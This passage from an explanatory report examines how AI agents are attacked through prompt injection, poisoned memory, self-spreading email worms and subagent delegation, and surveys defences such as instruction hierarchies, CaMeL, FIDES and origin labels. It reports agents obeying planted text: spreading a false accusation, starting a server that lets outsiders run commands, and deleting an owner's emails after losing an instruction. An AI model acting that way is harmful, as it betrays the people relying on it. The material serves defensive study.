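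Cerruti and colleagues found two main causes. The writer sometimes treated a statement by someone without authority as a change of permission, and sometimes failed to save a real change, so an old permission stayed in force. Repeating outdated information made the first mistake more likely. In procurement histories that differed only in the number of repetitions, the rate of false permissions was 0.5 percent with none, 17.5 percent with two and 13.4 percent with four.

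Records of an agent's own actions can also mislead it. After each request, the researchers added a line to the history recording the executor's decision. The writers created 171 permission records from these lines alone, compared with four when the added lines had no relevant content. The rate of unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out fell by 14.3 points. If Mara's assistant logs a payment to the supplier's new account, it could later mistake that entry for evidence that she had approved the account.

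Rebuilding the structured notes from the full history after every three batches of messages reduced the average rate of unauthorized actions from 27.7 to 4.3 percent. The rebuilds made the writer read up to three times as much text, and their benefit could disappear quickly. In one procurement test, the rate was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

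These were synthetic cases, but Cerruti and colleagues also cite a news report of a real failure in February 2026. An email agent's owner had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction during compaction and deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. Mara's assistant could similarly keep the rule that Tom may place orders but lose the rule that he may not change bank details.

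### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Agents can pass on attacks as well as false claims, as in the email worm that Greshake and colleagues predicted. An agent that follows the message's instructions sends a copy to everyone in its user's address book, and any recipient's agent that complies does the same, so the original attacker needs to reach only one mailbox.

Whether the message keeps spreading depends on how many agents each copy reaches and how many of them comply. If each user has 200 contacts whose agents all read their mail, and 0.5 percent comply, each compromised agent compromises one more on average. At 2 percent it compromises four, and the fifth round alone would add 1,024 agents (4^5). The spread would be slowed by overlapping address books, contacts who have no such agent, and agents that need approval before sending anything. But a message that works on one agent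 may work on many others that use the same model and similar settings.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) first demonstrated such a worm, Morris II, on email assistants in a test environment. The security company Radware later demonstrated ZombieAgent (2026), which involved ChatGPT.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues) includes one partial success and one failure. In the partial success, a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner, made a false accusation against an invented person and told Ash to spread it as widely as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them wrote to the researcher about the message. The researcher had also told Ash to ask other agents to post about the accusation, but the case doesn't show any recipient's agent sending it on, so this was not a full worm.

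In the other case, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice containing disguised instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. The request that succeeded was in plain language and appeared to come from the owner. This may have mattered more than any technical disguise, but two cases are too few to establish that.

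None of the real attacks described so far involved a message that spread by itself from one agent to the next. The closest was the fake invoice of October 2026, but its hidden text contained instructions for only one forward, to a single address. ChainDrop and the other npm worms spread by themselves outside research, but they didn't need a model to follow instructions in a message.

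## Training models to rank the sources of instructions

In most of the attacks described so far, a model acted on text from someone with no right to instruct it. Developers try to prevent this by training models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict.

Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank the sources of instructions in 2024. They compared existing models to a computer that runs everything "in kernel mode", with the full powers of the operating system. They ranked the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, above the user's messages, and those above text from tools. They then generated conversations with conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranking one. If Mara asks for a summary of an email and the email tells the assistant to forward her inbox, an assistant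 trained this way should write the summary and forward nothing. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) describes this work as the first attempt to solve the problem through training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority:

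1. Root: OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: other rules from OpenAI, which it can vary between products.
3. Developer: instructions from the business that builds on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that even the context can override.

Tool outputs and quoted text rank below all of these and have no authority. The model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

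Mara did that when she told her assistant to act on Tom's emails. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include steps for turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The assistant should point this out and ask the user before changing anything. OpenAI also wants the model to ask before any potentially harmful action if it is unclear where an instruction came from, for example because the user may have pasted text without reading it carefully.

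The wiki example is easy because few IT departments would ask for those changes, but Tom's forwarded note might contain nothing that looks wrong.

OpenAI's rules also cover approvals that another agent passes on, though less directly. The model has to work within an agreed scope, which sets out what it may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to that scope, and any subagents have to keep to it too. So if a mail agent reports that Mara has approved a new account, the payment assistant still needs approval from Mara herself.

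OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". The new version includes a new note that the model should not get round a restriction through delegation or other indirect means. For example, an assistant that isn't allowed to change bank details shouldn't ask another agent to do it. But OpenAI also moved its rule on limiting side effects from root to user level, so a user can explicitly override it.

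Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. These records can help an assistant interpret a vague request from Mara, but they are a poor source of permissions, since Cerruti and colleagues found that agents' notes often record permissions nobody gave.

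Anthropic gives its models a looser ranking. Askell and colleagues want Claude to trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that deploy it), then users, but say this is "not a strict hierarchy". For example, an operator that asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should take them into account when working out what the user wants. Claude could therefore still act on the email if someone entitled to give the instruction adds a line such as "please do what she asks below".

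Claude may also direct other copies of itself. It then acts as their operator or user, so they should follow its instructions. Anything they send back is a conversational input, and instructions in it carry no authority over the Claude directing them.

Two of Anthropic's other rules would suit Mara's office. An operator can give users more authority, but never more than the operator has. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust, though it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. By the same reasoning, an assistant could act more readily on an unverified request to hold a payment than on one to release it. A false hold could annoy a supplier, but Mara could easily lift it.

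### Why a few ranks cannot describe Tom

Tom's emails reach the model through a mail tool, so by default they rank the same as everything else the tool returns. His order for printer paper then has no more authority than spam. If Mara raises the rank of his emails so he can place orders, she also raises the rank of the fraudster's note when Tom forwards it.

A ranking also applies only when instructions conflict. In Bolliger and Jäger's formal definition, the model follows the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions but follows both if they are compatible. The forged note doesn't contradict anything Mara has told her assistant, because she never thought to forbid a change of account. A model that applied only this rule would update the record. OpenAI avoids the problem by giving tool outputs no authority, but then Tom needs delegated authority to order paper, and someone has to decide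 how far that authority extends.

More ranks wouldn't settle that, because a ranking puts everyone in a single line, while authority here depends on the matter as well as the person. Suppose only Tom can decide how much paper the firm orders, and only the supplier's sales manager can decide when it's delivered. Whichever of them ranks higher can overrule the other on a matter the other should decide.

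### Up to twelve ranks

More ranks could still help with a message that several people wrote. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches a priority to each instruction instead of each message, so one email could contain instructions with different priorities. The agent's software sets the priorities using information about the sources, and the prompt includes rules for resolving conflicts between instructions.

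They tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priorities, compared with two or three in earlier work. In 427 of the tasks, the model had to write a program given 12 style instructions. If one called for tabs and another for four spaces, the model had to obey the one with the higher priority. The other 426 were based on the instructions of 46 real agents. On average, each of these tasks had 12.8 instructions that the model had to follow and 6.6 that it had to ignore because others overrode them. The researchers assigned the priorities at random and didn't disguise any instruction as an attack.

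The best models passed fewer than half of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40 percent. Changing only how the prompt expressed the priorities lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 percent.

These scores understate how well the models followed individual instructions, because a single mistake failed the whole task. The coding tasks had six winning style instructions on average. A model that got each of them right 86 percent of the time, independently, would pass only about 40 percent of such tasks (0.86^6), even if all its programs worked. Some failures were probably ordinary lapses in following a long list. But performance also fell when Zhang and colleagues added priorities without making the rest of the task harder, so having to rank the instructions caused some of the failures.

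A 14 percent error rate per instruction would be tolerable for indentation but not for payments. Mara's software would also have to work out who wrote each part of Tom's email before assigning priorities, and forwarding often destroys that information.

### Penalties that grow with the gap

Bolliger and Jäger changed the training itself, so that some violations of the ranking cost the model more than others. They used five levels:

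- level 0: the platform's rules
- level 1: the developer's system prompt
- level 2: settings for the individual user
- level 3: the user's message
- level 4: data and tool outputs

Five levels make ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2), and the model has to learn which level takes priority in each. A typical training example contains a conflict between a higher level i and a lower level j, a good reply that follows level i, and a bad reply that follows level j.

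The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Standard DPO treats every such pair alike. Bolliger and Jäger subtract a margin, δ, that depends on the two levels:

loss = −log σ(β × Δr − δ(i, j))

Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Δr measures how far the model has shifted towards the good reply since an earlier, frozen copy of itself:

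Δr = log[π(good) / π_ref(good)] − log[π(bad) / π_ref(bad)]

Here π(good) is the probability that the model gives the good reply, and π_ref(good) is the same probability for the frozen copy. With a larger δ, Δr has to be larger before the loss becomes small, so the model has to favour the good reply more strongly.

The researchers compared two ways of setting the margin. The linear version is δ = α × (j − i), so it grows only with the gap between the levels. The bilateral version is δ = α × (j − i) × (4 − i), which also grows with the rank of the level that the bad reply overrides. With α at 0.3, the value they chose, some of the margins are:

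| Conflict | Linear margin | Bilateral margin |
|---|---|---|
| Platform rules and tool output | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Developer's prompt and tool output | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Platform rules and developer's prompt | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| User's message and tool output | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Before the model has shifted, Δr is 0, and the loss under the bilateral version is about 4.8 for a conflict between platform rules and a tool output, but only 0.85 for one between the user and a tool output.

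Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Averaged over the pairs, it chose the right instruction more often when trained with the bilateral margin than with standard DPO or the linear margin. It also wrongly refused harmless requests half as often as with standard DPO. This is encouraging because a model can easily learn to resist attacks by refusing too much. Bolliger and Jäger describe the choice between three and five levels as a trade-off between specialisation and generality.

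These margins don't suit Mara's case, however, because an email that tries to override her instructions creates a conflict between levels 3 and 4, which has the smallest margin in both versions. Bolliger and Jäger reason that breaking a platform's safety rules is more dangerous than overriding a user. That is often true, but the margin depends only on the ranks, not on what the text asks for, so it would be the same for a false phone number as for a false bank account.

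### When software gives text the wrong rank

A model can apply a ranking only if the software around it labels each piece of text correctly. OpenAI's 2025 definition of the "user" label was loose, since it covered input from end users and was also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that hand part of their work to a subagent. The main agent writes the assignment, and the software gives it to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent includes an attacker's request from a file in the assignment, that request gets the user's rank. Ye and colleagues had shown that models can mistake other text for the user's because of its style. Here the subagent reads the label correctly, but the software has labeled the attacker's request as the user's.

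In one test, a file asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to start a server that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. The main agent inspected the server's code, recognised the danger and refused. In another run, the main agent delegated the task to a subagent, which started the server. Both agents ran on GPT-5.5. The subagent also began without the main agent's information about where the request had come from, so the label may not fully explain the difference.

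Codex can also have a model review risky actions before they run. In this case, the reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved anything, but the reviewer had seen the main agent's assignment labeled as the user's.

He et al. tried 13 harmful goals, including data theft and running an attacker's code, on six coding agents. They achieved all 13 on every agent when its actions were unrestricted, and again under automatic review on the three agents that offer it. Once the hostile text had the user's rank, attacks succeeded 97.3 percent of the time on average. This figure leaves out cases where the main agent never passed the text on, so it overstates how often an attack would succeed from start to finish. When the text instead became part of a subagent's standing instructions, 80.3 percent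 of attempts succeeded. Scheduled tasks and long-running goals could raise the rank of text in the same way as delegation.

Mara's two agents could make this mistake with ordinary software. Her mail agent reads the forged bank note and asks the payment assistant to update the supplier's record. If the software delivers that request as a user message, the payment assistant sees an instruction from its user. Better training in the hierarchy wouldn't protect it, because the hierarchy requires it to obey the user. Anthropic's rule for subagents has the same weakness, since a subagent that correctly treats the directing agent as its user gives authority to whatever that agent passes on.

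### Judgement without a guarantee

Even so, trained judgement can handle cases that a simple rule can't. Askell and colleagues argue that judgement adapts to new situations, while rules can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly. A model with good judgement can see that a wiki's security advice is odd, and that Tom's "please do what she asks below" covers a copy of an order. Training also seems to work against many attacks, since some of the newer models Guo and colleagues tested resisted almost all the planted text.

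Training makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't rule out the wrong one, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes this caveat in its account of the new version. Published examples may not help much with the hardest cases either. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show the model what to do when the choice is difficult.

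Askell and colleagues acknowledge that firm rules make most sense when mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A change to a supplier's bank details meets all three conditions. The firm may never get the money back, convincing forgeries still fool models, and fraudsters profit from any exception the assistant makes. Mara could reasonably leave delivery dates to the assistant's judgement and set a fixed rule for bank details. Software outside the model would have to enforce that rule, because the model might also misapply a rule in its prompt.

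## Tracking origin and limiting actions outside the model

Ordinary software can attach an origin label, a record of where a piece of data came from, and check it before letting the assistant prepare a payment. The check works the same way every time, however persuasive the email is, though the software can't judge whether the supplier's note is genuine.

### Biba's rule and Tom's email

In a 1977 report for MITRE, an American research organisation, Kenneth Biba set out a model for protecting data from improper changes. Every program and file has an integrity level, and information from a lower level must not influence anything at a higher one. Under one version, the low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level and can no longer change anything above it. For data, this means that a result takes the label of its least trusted input:

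level of result = min(levels of all inputs)

Suppose Mara's firm gives level 3 to what Mara types, level 2 to what Tom writes and level 1 to text from outsiders. Its software requires level 2 for ordering paper and level 3 for changing a supplier's bank details. When Tom asks for ten boxes of paper, the assistant combines Mara's standing instruction with his email. The order gets level min(3, 2) = 2, which meets the requirement. When he forwards the supplier's note, the inputs also include an outsider's text, so the level is min(3, 2, 1) = 1 and the software blocks the change to the bank details.

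Rewriting the note doesn't help the fraudster. If a mail agent condenses it into one line, the line stays at level 1 because the agent produced it from level 1 text.

All this depends on the first label being right. The email arrives from Tom's account, so the software has to detect that he didn't write all of it. It could search the firm's server for the original, or give level 1 to every quotation and attachment. If Tom retypes the account number in a fresh email, the software can't detect that the number came from outside and will give it level 2. The record is then safe only because the firm requires level 3 to change it.

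### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* A privileged model plans the task without seeing any outside data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. If Mara asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice, CaMeL works roughly like this:

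1. The privileged model reads Mara's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and prepares the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the invoice email in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
4. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter checks where each value came from and whether the firm's policy allows that use.

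An instruction in the email to forward Mara's inbox has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step. But the fraudster can still supply a false account number, because the program needs one. Only the fourth step can stop that, and only if the policy forbids paying into an account number that came from an email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose one step at a time instead of planning everything in advance. When a tool returns data with a less trusted label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes the less trusted label. Software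 checks the labels before each tool call and can block a consequential action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it.

The developers of both systems tested them on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). FIDES stopped every attack when its label checks were on, while 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks off, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because the model could read a variable's contents and continue.

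The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them. (Scores under attack are harder to interpret, because some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.)

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
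| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent with the same checks, but 34 points lower than that of one without them. Its perfect security score is partly due to the test's design, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A firm has to choose its labels without knowing where an attacker will write.

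### What later tests found

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each paired with nine attacks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. When there was no attack, it completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the tasks with the checks on, about half as many as with them off. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a step that a sensible plan for the task would never include, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could work through the plan's own steps, and only label checks could reliably stop it.

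In one banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file using any of the tools, and two attacks succeeded even though planning in advance should have stopped them. If Mara tells her assistant to do whatever Tom asks, its planner could write the same kind of program.

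Garby and colleagues also built an agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats their system addresses. Mara's problem is very similar. If the assistant has to take an account number from a document, a label can show where the number came from but not whether it is correct.

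The tracking can also have gaps. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed their system to avoid such gaps and had a computer check their proof that it does.

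CaMeL fared much worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark in which agents often need to follow harmless instructions they find during a task. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, and it completed none of the tasks with any of them when there were no attacks. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4o completed 53 percent. CaMeL can ask a user to confirm an action, so it might do better outside an automated test.

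*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) reports that CaMeL cut the success rate of newly written attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 percent but completed only 27.5 percent of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that looks for malicious content, let 7.5 percent of the attacks succeed and completed 90 percent of tasks. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 cases, which would mean that PromptArmor let through only two more attacks than CaMeL. On AgentDyn, the same filter completed just 4 percent of tasks with GPT-4o. How much a defence reduces task completion therefore depends heavily on the work, and Mara's firm would have to measure it on its own tasks.

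### When one protected agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had put an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

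Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and data, which is held in variables that the receiving planner can't read. Mara's mail agent could then send the payment assistant the instruction "record the attached details", and the fraudster's words would stay in the attachment with their original label.

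The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. The attacks' average success rate was 12.9 percent with no protection, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and zero with the divided requests. The tests used no policies on the data itself, so they show that attackers couldn't add steps but don't rule out attackers supplying a false account number. On a separate set of professional tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Dividing the requests lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

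### Origin-bound authority

An agent's saved notes need protection for longer, because a note may lie unused for weeks before the agent acts on it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, published in June, argues that many defences rely on evidence an attacker can alter. Some judge a note by what it says, and others by a record of which earlier notes it came from. An attacker can defeat them in three ways:

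- The agent rewrites a hostile web page in its own words, and the link to the page disappears.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text.
- The attacker plants several notes that seem to confirm one another.

In Louck's scheme, software labels each item when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel the item came through, such as the user's own prompt, an authenticated tool or an outside web page, and never on the content. A note's claim to come from the finance department therefore doesn't change its label. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

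Before a consequential action, the software checks the origin of the most important value, such as the account that will receive a payment. If the value came from an untrusted item, the software allows the action only if two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. Parties count as independent only if they have separate identities, administrators and data sources. An internal supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two copies of the same web page would not.

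Louck's main theorem has three parts:

1. An attacker can fool any check that relies on content, or on links that rewriting can break.
2. A system that doesn't record origin when it saves an item can end up acting on untrusted data.
3. If labels follow origin, and only two independent trusted parties or the user can approve an untrusted value, no untrusted item can cause a consequential action without that approval.

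The first part holds because two notes can have identical wording even if Mara typed one and the agent rewrote the other from a hostile web page. A check based only on wording must allow both or block both.

The third part only requires looking at the four things that can happen to an item. Saving a new item doesn't change any existing one. Rewriting changes words and links, which the check never uses. Raising an item's authority requires two independent trusted parties. Acting requires the conditions that define safety. So if the system is safe before any of these steps, it is safe afterwards. A computer checked all 3,270 possible states of a small version with three memory slots, and that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck extends the argument by hand to systems of any size.

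The third part is close to true by definition, because the scheme permits an action only when the definition of safety does. The theorem is still useful because it shows that an attacker must get a false label accepted, compromise two independent parties, or take over the channel through which the user approves actions.

Louck tested the scheme on eight models. Attacks that used the three methods of disguise succeeded 68 percent of the time without protection and never succeeded with the scheme in place. The agents could still carry out every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. Systems modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, but the comparison is unfair because Louck's versions assumed that everything in memory was clean, so they could not have stopped an attack through memory.

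### A compromised tool and a hijacked colleague

The scheme's guarantee depends on correct labels, and Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. If an intruder controls the firm's supplier register, the software still labels the register's output as trusted because the connection is authentic.

The two-party rule offers limited protection here because it applies only to values from untrusted items. In Louck's tests, one compromised party couldn't get an untrusted value approved, while two independent ones succeeded 67 percent of the time. But under Louck's published procedure, a value from a trusted tool needs no confirmation, so an intruder who controls the register can enter a false account number there.

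A colleague's hijacked account exposes the same gap. If the firm treats Tom's account as a trusted channel, the software labels a thief's messages from it as trusted and doesn't require confirmation from anyone else. The label correctly identifies the account but doesn't show who was typing, and Tom's own messages would get the same label if he were dishonest.

The firm could close much of this gap by requiring two independent parties to approve any change to bank details. Tom's account could be one, so a thief who controlled it would still need the other. A colleague's mailbox shouldn't count as the second party, because the same administrator runs both accounts. When Louck's software treated two compromised parties with a shared administrator or data source as one, the attack success rate fell from 67 percent to zero. If the second party were the bank, an intruder in the supplier's mail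 system couldn't change the details through that system alone.

The scheme also leaves the agent's answers unprotected. A false note could still distort a summary that Mara reads before she approves a payment.

### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

The most common objection to origin labels is that they spread. Under the low-water-mark rule, one untrusted item lowers the label of everything that follows. If one in ten items contains an outsider's text and the assistant reads 20 in a session, the session has an 88 percent chance of becoming untrusted (1 − 0.9^20). In a typical inbox, the first email might make it untrusted. Tom's order for paper would then fail because the assistant had read a newsletter beforehand.

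In the FIDES banking results, simple label checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8 to 37.5 percent. Many of the tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the checks forbid.

One reply is to label parts of a message separately. For example, mail servers can authenticate the domain in the sender's address, so software can trust that part of an email without trusting the body. FIDES hides only the untrusted fields from the model. Costa and colleagues also describe a label that lists everyone who might have written a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, it combines their lists. Unlike a single ranking of people, these lists would let Mara's firm accept an order for paper if only she or Tom could have written it, and a delivery date if only she or the supplier's sales manager could have.

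Another option is to extract only fixed fields. FIDES can have its quarantined model answer yes or no to a question about an email, such as whether the email asks for a change of bank details. An attacker may be able to cause a wrong answer, but can't put an instruction in it. If a yes only puts a payment on hold, a false yes does little more than delay the payment. But an account number is also a fixed field, and an attacker can supply a false one in the correct format.

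In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues describe a bill that contains the real payee's account and a demand for a "service fee" payable to the attacker. Both payments would use the same tool and the same document, so a label for the whole document can't distinguish them. Where possible, SIEVE decides before the task starts which named field each value must come from, and ordinary code checks that the value came from that field. A model assesses the unclear cases, and SIEVE then approves the action, blocks it or asks the user.

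On AgentDojo, 0.34 percent of attacks succeeded against SIEVE, and it completed 87.6 percent of tasks when there was no attack. On AgentLure, where the agent has to work out from documents what to do, 5.94 percent of attacks succeeded. In these tests, software simulated the user and answered SIEVE's questions. A busy person might answer them less carefully.

### Widening what the agent may rely on

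Zhang and Lu's ATrust starts by trusting only the user's request and expands the range of trusted information during the task. After each tool call, a small model trained for the purpose divides the result into pieces and keeps only those the task needs. It then uses those pieces to help judge the next result.

With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust cut the attack success rate from 37.8 to 4.4 percent. It also raised the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack from 53 to 63 percent, perhaps because the agent had less irrelevant text to read. Expanding the trusted range seems to improve security. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 3.6 percent of the time against the full system and 14.0 percent of the time when the small model could compare results only with the original request.

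Zhang and Lu also tried attacks aimed at ATrust itself. Automatic rewording raised the success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 3.6 to 8.3 percent. A sentence asserting that the sources were trustworthy raised it to 12.1 percent. Such a sentence wouldn't change Louck's labels, because they don't depend on content.

ATrust thus gets more work done but with less certainty, since a model again decides what to let in. It also selects by relevance, which doesn't suit Mara's problem, because a note about the supplier's new bank account is highly relevant when her assistant is about to pay the supplier.

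### Endorsement by the user and by others

The remaining way to deal with the spread of labels is to let someone deliberately endorse an untrusted value. Garby and colleagues' agent decides which data to endorse when it writes its plan, before it reads anything an attacker could have written. This allowed some banking tasks that strict labels would block, but it also let the two successful attacks through, because the agent had endorsed a file's contents before reading them.

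*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) makes the endorsement much narrower. It treats as trusted only what the user types and what the user confirms after seeing the exact value on screen. The main model works with placeholders for everything else. The paper proves that a value reaches a sensitive tool only if the user typed it exactly or confirmed it, character for character, for that tool. Mara would see the new account number, her original instruction and the source before anything changed.

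Once Mara has confirmed the number, however, the assistant can reuse it with the payment tool for any purpose, such as paying another supplier's invoice into that account, without asking her again. Louck's user authorisation covers one payment of one amount and then expires. This is safer, but the assistant has to ask Mara more often.

A language model can also give the confirmation. In tests on poisoned memory with four main models, no attacks succeeded when a language model decided whether to accept each request. Even when the software accepted every request, at most 10 percent of attacks succeeded. The percentages are consistent with about 20 attacks per setting. With that many attacks, a defence that failed 5 percent of the time would have a 36 percent chance of stopping them all (0.95^20, if the attacks were independent).

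PerMIT also lets several parties share the checking. Each confirmation endorses that exact content, with one vote per identity. When an entry in a shared memory has enough endorsements, other users can rely on it without checking it themselves. If someone rejects an entry, the next 31 eligible users who need it act as a panel. It takes 20 acceptances to clear the entry and 12 rejections to remove it.

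In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing endorsements reduced the number of approvals each user had to give by 38 percent. Given the reviewers' assumed accuracy, a poisoned entry had at most a 0.9 percent chance of gaining shared approval at each attempt. Jiang, Bai and colleagues also planted 12 hostile entries in real communities of AI agents, and none gained shared approval. These attacks did not keep adapting to the reviewers, and the researchers leave attacks that do as an open question.

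Requiring more endorsements eventually stops helping, because a poisoned entry can also get through the fixed-size panel. The reviewers' accuracy and independence matter more, since shared errors make the community more likely to approve false entries and remove true ones. Shared endorsement therefore works best for facts that many people can check for themselves, such as how to use common software. If a fraudster sends the same forged bank notice to a supplier's customers, and they endorse it because it looks right, their votes add little to what Mara already has from Tom.

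## A graded trust policy, worked through, and its costs

Origin labels let software enforce a policy, but Mara's firm still has to write one. Her original policy for Tom was simply to do what he asked. Under graded trust, whether to act on a request depends on who wrote it, what action it calls for and how much harm would follow if it were false.

### A policy for five kinds of request

The table has three possible answers. "Act" means the assistant carries out the request. "Ask" means it waits until someone confirms the request through a channel the sender doesn't control. "Refuse" means it doesn't carry out the request and tells Mara about it.

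| Request | Mara | Tom's own words | Text Tom forwards | A stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message and tell Mara what it says | Act: it is her mail | Act: only Mara sees the result | Act: report it as the outsider's claim | Act: report it as a claim, and load no links or images |
| Draft a reply | Act: she reads it before it goes out | Act: Mara still has to send it | Act: use only what is in the thread | Act: use no internal files, which a draft could leak |
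| Book something for $20 | Act: the loss would be small | Act: Mara lets him do this | Act if Tom's covering line adopts the request, otherwise ask | Refuse: no authority |
| Share a file | Act, but ask if the file is confidential and the recipient new | Act for copies of orders, ask for anything else | Ask: the recipient may be the attacker | Refuse: no authority |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask: someone may have stolen her account or fooled her | Refuse: he may place orders, not edit supplier records | Refuse: Tom can't lend authority he lacks | Refuse: no authority |

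The assistant refuses a request when its author lacks authority over what is requested, as a stranger does over the firm's files and Tom does over supplier records. When the author does have authority, the assistant decides whether to act or ask based on the likely loss. It also asks when it can't tell from Tom's covering line whether he is adopting a forwarded request as his own.

An honest supplier can still get its account changed after a refusal. Once Mara hears about the new account, she can call the supplier and order the change herself.

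Software has to sort text into these columns and will sometimes get it wrong, for example when Tom retypes an outsider's account number. The bottom row has the same answer in both of Tom's columns so that this mistake doesn't change the outcome.

### When a question is worth its cost

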